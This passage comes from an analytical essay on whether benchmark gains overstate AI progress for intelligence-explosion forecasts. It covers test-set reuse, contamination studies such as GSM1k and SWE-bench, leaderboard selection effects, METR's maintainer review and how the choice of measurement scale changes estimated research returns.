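One remedy is to limit what researchers can learn from the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout, "holdout" being another word for a test set. Researchers can do anything they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout only through an algorithm, which works like this:

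1. A researcher submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates its average on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted its training data, and the algorithm returns an average with random noise added.

The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single test example, a property called differential privacy. Researchers therefore learn too little about individual examples to fit their models to them. The number of checks the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks stays below a limit that grows with the square of the holdout's size. That limit could be a problem for large neural networks, which often score almost perfectly on their training data and so would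 fail many checks.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no training scores. It keeps a record of the lowest error rate so far and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If it beats the record by more than a fixed step η (eta), publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new record.
3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

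The Ladder announces a new record only when a model beats the previous best by at least a step η. An error rate can't fall below zero, so there can be only about 1/η new records. With a step of 1 percentage point, that is about 100, even if people submit a million models. All other submissions get the same uninformative reply. This leaves few possible histories of replies, so the bound has to cover far fewer models, and the leaderboard's error falls to about (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples. The Ladder achieves this by tracking only the best model instead of giving every submission an accurate score. No method can get below an error of order √(log k / n).

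It has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to overfit it severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that its guarantee holds only if the test set grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has.

The Ladder may matter more as an explanation than as a tool. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the record are in effect running the Ladder. They ignore small fluctuations in score, so they can't fit their models to those fluctuations. In a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even though the leaderboard showed scores to five decimal places. Rescoring the contest with the Ladder hardly changed the top ten.

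### New test sets for old benchmarks

The most direct way to look for adaptive overfitting is to build a new test set and evaluate old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, labelled them following the original instructions, and tested models from about a decade of research.

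Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When Recht and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the best ImageNet model lost about 6 points, which they equate with five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones:

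- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19.

The slope is the important number for a growth rate because the constant cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. A gain of 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponds to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than early ones did, so the old tests did not overstate growth in percentage points. If later models had adapted more and more to the old test, they would have lost more than early models, and the slope would be below 1. If all recent progress had been adaptive overfitting, the new scores would have stopped rising.

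A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting when accuracy is measured on other scales. A model with 98% accuracy makes few mistakes, so it tends to lose fewer percentage points than a model with 86% when the images get a little harder. Harder images alone can therefore push the slope above 1, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting. The table compares an early model with the best one on each benchmark. I calculated the last row from Recht and colleagues' accuracy figures.

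| | CIFAR-10, old test | CIFAR-10, new test | ImageNet, old test | ImageNet, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 85.6% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 12.8 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Gain in log-odds | 2.34 | 2.06 | 1.32 | 1.20 |

Measured in log-odds, the gain is 12% smaller on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the old one, and 9% smaller on the new ImageNet test. Adaptive overfitting could explain this, but so could a wider mix of easy and hard images in the new tests, which would bring models' log-odds scores closer together. For CIFAR-10, chance could also account for much of the difference, since the new test has only 2,000 images. If overfitting caused the whole shortfall, an r calculated from the old log-odds scores would be about 14% too high on CIFAR-10 and 10% too high on ImageNet. This error is small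 compared with the uncertainty about research inputs.

Recht and colleagues think the drop in accuracy came mainly from harder images. Random variation can't explain it, because a test of 10,000 images should be accurate to within about 1 point. To see how much the choice of images matters, they built three new ImageNet tests from the same pool of correctly labeled images. They chose the images for each test based on the share of paid workers who had picked an image as an example of its class. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the old test when the new one used the images workers picked most often. They scored 11.8 points lower on the test whose selection rates most closely matched the original's.

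This shows that small choices can change accuracy by 14 points, but it doesn't identify the cause of the original drop. The test set with the largest drop most closely matched the old one on their only measure of difficulty. They also concede that adaptation might have inflated all models' accuracy by about the same amount. In that case, the accuracy figures would be too high, but the gains in percentage points would be unaffected.

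Yadav and Bottou also observed no overfitting when they built a new test set for the digit benchmark MNIST. Kaggle contests provide a cleaner comparison than a newly collected test, because the organisers split one dataset at random. Participants see scores on one part throughout the contest, and a single evaluation on the other part decides the final ranking. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Møllersen and Holsbø say that several of the study's analyses do indicate overfitting. A contest also gives people much less time to adapt to the test set than CIFAR-10 did.

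In his essay for the Max Planck Institute, Hardt starts from results like these to explain why benchmarks worked. He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings, unlike accuracy figures, carry over to new data. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, and found the same ranking when they retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it. But a growth rate can't be calculated from a ranking alone, so the fitted slopes are stronger evidence here.

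### Why there was so little overfitting

If researchers ignore all but clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt suggest, they adapt to the test set less than the worst case allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. This similarity also shrinks selection bias. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of the images right and the same 4.7% wrong.

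Even without this similarity, researchers could use ImageNet's 50,000 test images to evaluate 257,397 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises the number of models about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest, it rises to about 100 million. That assumption isn't exactly true, but Mania and colleagues expect that real models depart from it in ways that would allow even more.

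Similarity between models also limits overfitting to the test set when the search is adaptive. Mania and colleagues examined a program that designs neural networks for CIFAR-10 by trying variants and building on the results. Pairs of its candidate networks agreed on about 97.5% of the images. Choosing among models that give nearly the same answers leaves little room to exploit the quirks of a test set.

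The number of classes probably matters too. When a question has a thousand possible answers, a wrong guess reveals little about the right one. Theoretical work by Feldman and colleagues supports this, so reusing ImageNet's test set should create less false progress than reusing a test of yes-or-no questions.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much test scores are inflated when researchers openly break the rule against tuning on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. The experiment covered two image benchmarks and three small language tasks, with eight model designs for each. In each of 30 runs per design, they split the data afresh, tried 30 random settings, and picked the best setting twice, once by its score on a separate validation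 set and once by its score on the test set. The inflation is the difference in test score between the two picks.

The advantage from reusing the test set was positive for every design but mostly small. It averaged 0.08 to 0.18 points across designs on CIFAR-10, and 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks, which have far fewer examples. In 35 of 40 cases it was smaller than the ordinary variation from run to run. When every model had the same advantage, the ranking changed on only two of the language tasks, where one pair of adjacent models swapped places.

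They also fitted a line to the inflated scores against the uninflated ones, reversing the axes that Recht and colleagues used. Here a slope above 1 would mean that tuning on the test set exaggerates gains. The slopes ranged from 0.91 to 1.02, so even the highest would overstate gains by only 2%.

The bias would be larger if tuning on the test set became more common over time. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. A field that gradually switched from validation sets to test sets for tuning would show some false progress, a one-time gain of at most about 3 points on tasks like these.

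Random search is also a weak test of adaptation, because it doesn't use one result to choose the next setting. The experiment mostly measures selection among 30 tries. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer search methods, or people adjusting settings by hand, could produce larger gaps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines whether such searches can choose settings that look better on the tuning data but do worse on new data. It found that this happened in about 40% of runs.

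### Where the reassurance may not carry over

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, where each model gets one score on a large test set. Language model benchmarks often combine many tasks, and leaderboards may show a score for each. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this weakens the Ladder explanation, because a model can be the best in many different ways.

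Suppose three models, submitted in order, have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. If the leaderboard ranks models by average error, only the second sets a new record after the first, and developers learn nothing from the third. If users can choose how to weight the tasks, each model is the best under some weighting. Every submission can then show an improvement, so a developer who responds only to clear improvements still gets plenty of feedback to adapt to.

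Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the required test set size can depend heavily on the number of tasks or other criteria. If that number is fixed, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log k to keep the best scores accurate for k submissions. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set has to grow in proportion to √k, as it does when researchers demand an accurate answer to every adaptive question. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

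They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attack is a version of Blum and Hardt's vote:

1. Pick two language models with different strengths.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models according to a random rule.
3. Submit the routers to a leaderboard that uses one part of the test questions.
4. Use the feedback to select routers, and combine them into a final one by majority vote.

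In one version of the experiment, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it was a new record. In the other, it showed the router's results on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi counted a false winner when the final router came first on the leaderboard's questions but not on questions they had held back. On average across the four benchmarks, this happened in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with results by task. The gap was widest on the HELM Lite benchmark, where the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. The final router did not come first on the held-back questions in any trial.

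The attack submitted 32,768 random routers on three of the benchmarks, which no ordinary developer would do, and Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often normal work runs into this problem. Their result removes a reason to trust language-model scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are inflated. Showing that would require testing old language models on new questions.

Small test sets are a more certain problem. The guarantee for 257,397 models relies on ImageNet's 50,000 images. On a 500-question test, the score of a single model with a true accuracy of 80% is more likely than not to be off by more than 1 point, even before any selection or adaptation. Automated search adds to the problem by making more attempts, and unlike random search it can learn from each result. The similarity of the models may again limit the damage, but Mania and colleagues measured that only for image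 classifiers.

The replications on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also compared models trained mostly on the same public images. Language-model developers choose their own data, often from the web, and one model may have trained on much more material that resembles the test than another. Hardt therefore doubts that even the rankings of language models are as reliable as those of the ImageNet era. He also says that on tests with many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. Contamination and private testing of many variants can inflate scores further, and a study of public image benchmarks can't measure by how much.

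## Do language-model gains hold up on new questions and in real work?

Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, so they can end up in language models' training text. Developers can also train models on material that resembles a benchmark without copying its questions, and they choose which version of a model to enter and which scores to publish.

All of this can inflate scores, but inflation biases a growth rate only if later models' scores are more inflated than earlier ones'. Few studies measure inflation at more than one date.

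### New problems for an old arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. To find out how much of such scores came from contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

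For each new problem, a writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps and wrote another that took that many, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues threw out any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. After a further audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

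The two sets appear equally hard. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. A drop in a model's score is therefore better evidence of inflation here than in Recht and colleagues' replications, where the new images were probably harder.

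| Model | GSM8k (old) | GSM1k (new) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Among the models tested, Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, had the largest drop in score from the old problems to the new ones. The leading models of the time did about as well on both. Chance alone can produce a difference of 3 or 4 points, so the small gaps in either direction mean little.

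Later models' gains over earlier ones were also similar on the two tests. Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 7B, its predecessor from Meta, by 36.1 points on the old problems and 33.2 on the new ones. Both gains are 1.82 in log-odds, so on that scale the old problems don't overstate progress even for this family, whose gap between old and new scores doubled. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 17.1 points on the old problems and 17.9 on the new ones. Contamination thus seems to have had little effect on how much the best GSM8k scores rose.

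The gaps for individual models are less certain, because they depend on the prompt. With different worked examples in the prompt, the gap for Llama 3 8B fell from 5.4 points to 1.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from 3.1 points better on the new problems to 6.4 points worse, while its score on the old ones rose from 18.7% to 76.0%. The automatic scoring marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format, and these errors can easily be larger than a contamination effect of a few points.

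Zhang and colleagues suggest that leading models may have shown no gap either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models are good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for only its largest model.

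If they are right, the result may not hold on harder benchmarks, where having seen the answers could raise a strong model's score more. Memorisation also can't inflate the top GSM8k scores by much, because a model that can truly solve 93% of such problems can gain at most 7 points by memorising the rest.

### Practising for the test

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test problems, a sign that they had been trained on them, tended to have larger gaps. But the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability and had one of the largest gaps, while the Llemma models had a few of the test problems in their training data and showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

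New questions can detect only part of this. GSM1k has the same format as GSM8k, so training on short word problems in general should raise both scores and leave no gap between them.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice training on the test task. They distinguish it from contamination and don't regard it as malpractice. A developer who expects people to judge a model by MMLU, for example, may reasonably train it on other multiple-choice questions. But a comparison between two models then partly measures which one had more of this training.

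They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Suppose an older and a newer model were trained with equal computation and score 50% and 60% on a multiple-choice test. Both then train on the same large set of practice questions. If both then score 65%, the 10-point difference came from the newer model's extra practice. If the older model reaches 60% and the newer one 65%, half of the difference remains, and better methods or data may explain it.

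Before this adjustment, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that advantage disappeared, and accuracy rose with training computation along the same curve for both groups.

Here the inflation clearly grew over time, because newer models had more practice. An analyst who used the rise in MMLU scores at fixed computation to measure the output of research on better training methods would have been measuring the spread of practice instead. Correcting for practice would reduce that output, and the r calculated from it, to about zero.

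That conclusion is probably too strong for AI research as a whole. MMLU is a single benchmark, and better methods may improve abilities it does not test. The shared training may also overcorrect, if the practice material teaches some of the subject matter as well as the format. Finally, practice counts as inflation if MMLU is meant to measure general knowledge, but not if it is meant to measure skill at multiple-choice exams.

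The growth bias should also end once all developers practise as much as is useful, although the scores stay inflated. It can start again with each new kind of benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The benchmarks include three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. This kind of filtering can remove copied questions, but the remaining tasks still provide practice in the kind of work the benchmark tests.

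### Choosing which model to enter

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts themselves, so there are no fixed questions to leak. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 50 points above should win about 57%.

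Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Chatbot Arena.

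To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who keeps the best of several versions whose ratings are drawn from a distribution with an average of 1,200. Their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the versions' ratings differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

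The operators' figure is about right if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good versions should be rated about 14 points too high. As with selection among noisy test scores, the expected gain grows slowly with more attempts, rising by only 4 or 5 points between 10 versions and 50.

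But developers choose among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. When they entered the same smaller model twice, it scored 1,069 and 1,052. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the two 32B versions truly differed. Any true difference between them would remain after new votes.

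LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find the version of a model that people like best. This is a fair defence if developers release that version to the public and if the votes measure the ability that matters. Meta's Llama 4 entry did not meet the first condition. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version separately.

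Developers can also train on conversations from the site. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the gain with human voters could differ. Such training would probably still give some advantage.

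Private testing should have raised the top ratings once, as developers took it up, and the bias should have grown very slowly after that. Training on Arena data could distort the growth in ratings for longer, because developers collect more of the data each year. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Neither side has measured how the inflation in ratings changed from year to year.

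Arena has since changed its rules somewhat. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 30, 2026), developers can still test several versions of a model and see the results privately. But if a model was tested before release, its score is now marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, which should remove most of the luck from new scores. Developers still don't have to publish the results of the versions they discard, although Singh and colleagues had recommended requiring this.

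They also complained that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. This matters for comparisons across years because new models rarely face very old ones. Their ratings can be compared only through a chain of models in between, and retiring models can weaken that chain. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promises a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, which makes the problem easier to see but doesn't restore the missing contests.

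### Bug fixes that models had already seen

SWE-bench tests models on real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The problems and their solutions are public, and model developers commonly train on the projects they come from.

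OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of a particular solution and rejected others that worked.
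- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.
- In 5.1%, there were other faults.

Even if all 362 problems outside the audit are sound, about 16% of the full benchmark's problems are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that does its own runs of the benchmark, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. By OpenAI's count, a model with no prior knowledge of the problems would be unlikely to score above 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

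Contamination is especially useful on such problems. One hidden test requires a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't specified in the problem description. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning included the point that the parameter had probably been added in a particular later release of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. The record had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so contamination could account for all of that rise, but only if earlier record-holders had failed nearly all of these problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many they solved.

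OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. The published examples are convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the problems, though OpenAI doesn't report how many problems were affected and didn't test older models this way. Its conclusion that gains "increasingly" reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published data can't confirm it.

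OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public problems. One, by AI agents and a researcher, found that 27.4% were broken, and the other, by engineers, found that 34.1% were. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so loose that incomplete fixes passed. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

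A score of 80.3% must include some broken problems, since only 66% to 73% are sound. But broken problems can't explain the whole rise. Even if the first model solved only sound problems and the latest one solved every broken problem, the share of sound problems solved still rose from 35% to 70%, using the engineers' count. This calculation assumes that the reviewers found all the broken problems and that models had not memorised solutions to the sound ones. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

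*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends tests that add new questions every month and private test sets with strictly limited access. Measuring progress with new questions also requires running older models on each batch, because otherwise an easier batch will look like progress.

### What maintainers would accept

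Real software projects ask more of a bug fix than that it pass some tests. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study from an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies this standard to SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

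Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the hidden tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and were not told whether a human or an AI had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes they would accept for 34% of problems gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

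After this adjustment, the models' scores on the hidden tests were still 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed. The models might have done better under other conditions. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after review, and METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the code quality problems.

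The evidence about growth is much weaker. The table gives the difference between the two trends. A positive number means that test scores rose faster than acceptance rates.

| Comparison | Difference, points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that set a record, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
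| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest project only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR treats the main result of 9.6 points as only weak evidence that real usefulness grew more slowly than the scores. The estimate for record-setting models is the most relevant to a state-of-the-art curve, but it is too uncertain to be of much use.

The comparison also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or proportionally. The adjusted and unadjusted results differ only in the division by 0.68, so we can work backwards to the underlying trends. Test scores averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance rates averaged about 33% and rose by about 18 points a year. Relative to these averages, test scores grew by 49% a year and acceptance rates by 55%, so the benchmark did not exaggerate proportional growth. If maintainers always accepted the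 same fraction of passing changes, the gap in points would widen as scores rose, even though both rates would grow by the same proportion.

In the same figures, test scores grew about 40% faster than acceptance rates when both are measured in log-odds. An r based on the test scores would then be about 40% too high, although the data are also compatible with no bias.

METR also converts both measures into a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon is about 50 minutes by the hidden tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The earliest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had horizons of 4 and 2 minutes. The horizon doubled about 3.6 times by the tests and twice by the maintainers' decisions, which would make r about 1.8 times too high. METR warns against relying on this comparison, since most of the problems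 take people a similar amount of time and the estimated difference in doubling times has a very large margin of error.

Tests can also understate progress, as the benchmark probably did between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure.

The growth bias may increase as models take on longer tasks and scores become a poorer measure of usefulness. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) argues that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while work that takes weeks or months depends on other people and on goals that change along the way. METR's study can't test whether the bias increases with longer tasks, because the human fixes in its sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average.

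The work that matters for takeoff forecasts is AI research, and coding is only part of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect tasks such as coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. They propose also tracking other evidence, including how researchers spend their time and controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI.

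## What happens to the growth rate when scores near the ceiling?

Suppose the record on a benchmark rises from 90% to 98.75% over four years, as in this invented series:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.66 | 4.37 |

Progress has almost stopped when measured by accuracy, which grows by 5.6% in the first year, 2.6% in the second and 1.3% in the third. But it is steady when measured by the error rate, which halves every year, or by the log-odds, which rise by nearly equal steps of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71.

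If research effort doubled every year, the naive r would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 with accuracy as the output. With the inverse of the error rate as the output, r would be exactly 1, and with the odds it would be slightly above 1. The scales differ much less in the middle of the range, where a rise from 45% to 50% is an 11% gain in accuracy and a 9% cut in errors.

### When each scale makes sense

Accuracy is a reasonable scale when each completed task has the same value and a failure does no harm beyond leaving that task undone. For example, if a post office's software reads the addresses on 900 out of 1,000 letters in the first year and 950 in the second, the gain is 5.6%.

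The error rate is a better scale when failures are the main cost. If the same post office pays people to read the remaining letters, it needs half as many people each year. The error rate also matters for long tasks where every step has to succeed. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. That rises to about 14 steps at 95%, 27 at 97.5%, and 55 at 98.75%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system can't correct them, so it probably exaggerates the benefit for a system that checks its own work.

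Log-odds are convenient for following a benchmark from near zero to near the ceiling. Moves from 1% to 2% and from 98% to 99% are both gains of 0.70 in log-odds. But this symmetry comes from the formula and doesn't show that the two gains required equal ability or are equally useful.

### Why rescaling changes r

Even if everyone agrees to measure the growth of some quantity A, they could equally well measure its square or its square root. Let B = A^k for some constant k. Then log B = k log A, so B grows k times as fast as A. Research effort is the same in both cases, so

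r_B = k g_A / g_I = k r.

The full equation gives the same result. Substituting A = B^(1/k) into the Jones law gives

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

The exponent β has become β/k, λ has not changed, and their ratio is therefore k times as large.

In their Stockfish estimate, Erdil and colleagues convert a gain of ΔE Elo points into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143). Halving the constant 143 would square every factor and raise their r from 0.83 to 1.65, without any change in the chess program or its developers.

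A constant k cancels out of the acceleration ratio, but the effect of switching from accuracy to error rates doesn't, because the switch stretches the scale more near the ceiling than elsewhere. It can therefore turn a slowdown into steady growth, as in the first table.

### Why the threshold moves too

The threshold for acceleration scales with k, so a forecaster can't produce a software intelligence explosion by choosing a large k.

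Suppose AI does all AI research, and a 1% rise in measured output A raises the amount of research labour by m%. Then I is proportional to A^m, and the Jones law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(mλ−β). Growth speeds up if mλ is greater than β, which means that

r > 1/m.

If we replace A with B = A^k, a 1% rise in B raises research labour by (m/k)%, so the threshold changes from 1/m to k/m. Since r is also multiplied by k, the forecast stays the same.

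The usual threshold of r = 1 therefore applies only if m = 1, meaning that doubling the measured output doubles research labour. Forethought assumes this in its simulations. The assumption is natural for the efficiency of running AI systems, because if each system needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with a model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The second takes three papers, but there are now two researchers, so it takes only 1.5 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress keeps speeding up. If each takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

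Suppose that a doubling of measured output adds only 41% to the research workforce, instead of 100%. The papers needed are still 2, 3 and 4.5, so r is the same as in the accelerating case. But the workforce grows from 1 to 1.41 and then 2, so the doublings take 2, 2.12 and 2.25 months. Progress slows because m is 0.5, which puts the threshold at 2, and r is below that.

Forethought extends the model to capability improvements by counting one as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This puts capability on the right scale, but Forethought considers it very hard to measure. In its example, ChatGPT, developers modified an existing model to hold informative conversations and added a convenient interface, and it is not obvious how many doublings those changes amount to.

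Raw benchmark scores have the same problem. Nobody knows how much more AI research a system could do if its ImageNet accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. The value of m could also change along the scale, for example if the first gains make a system usable for research and the last few make little difference. Without some estimate of m, comparing an r calculated from benchmark scores with the threshold is meaningless, even if the scores aren't inflated.

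### Wrong answers in the answer key

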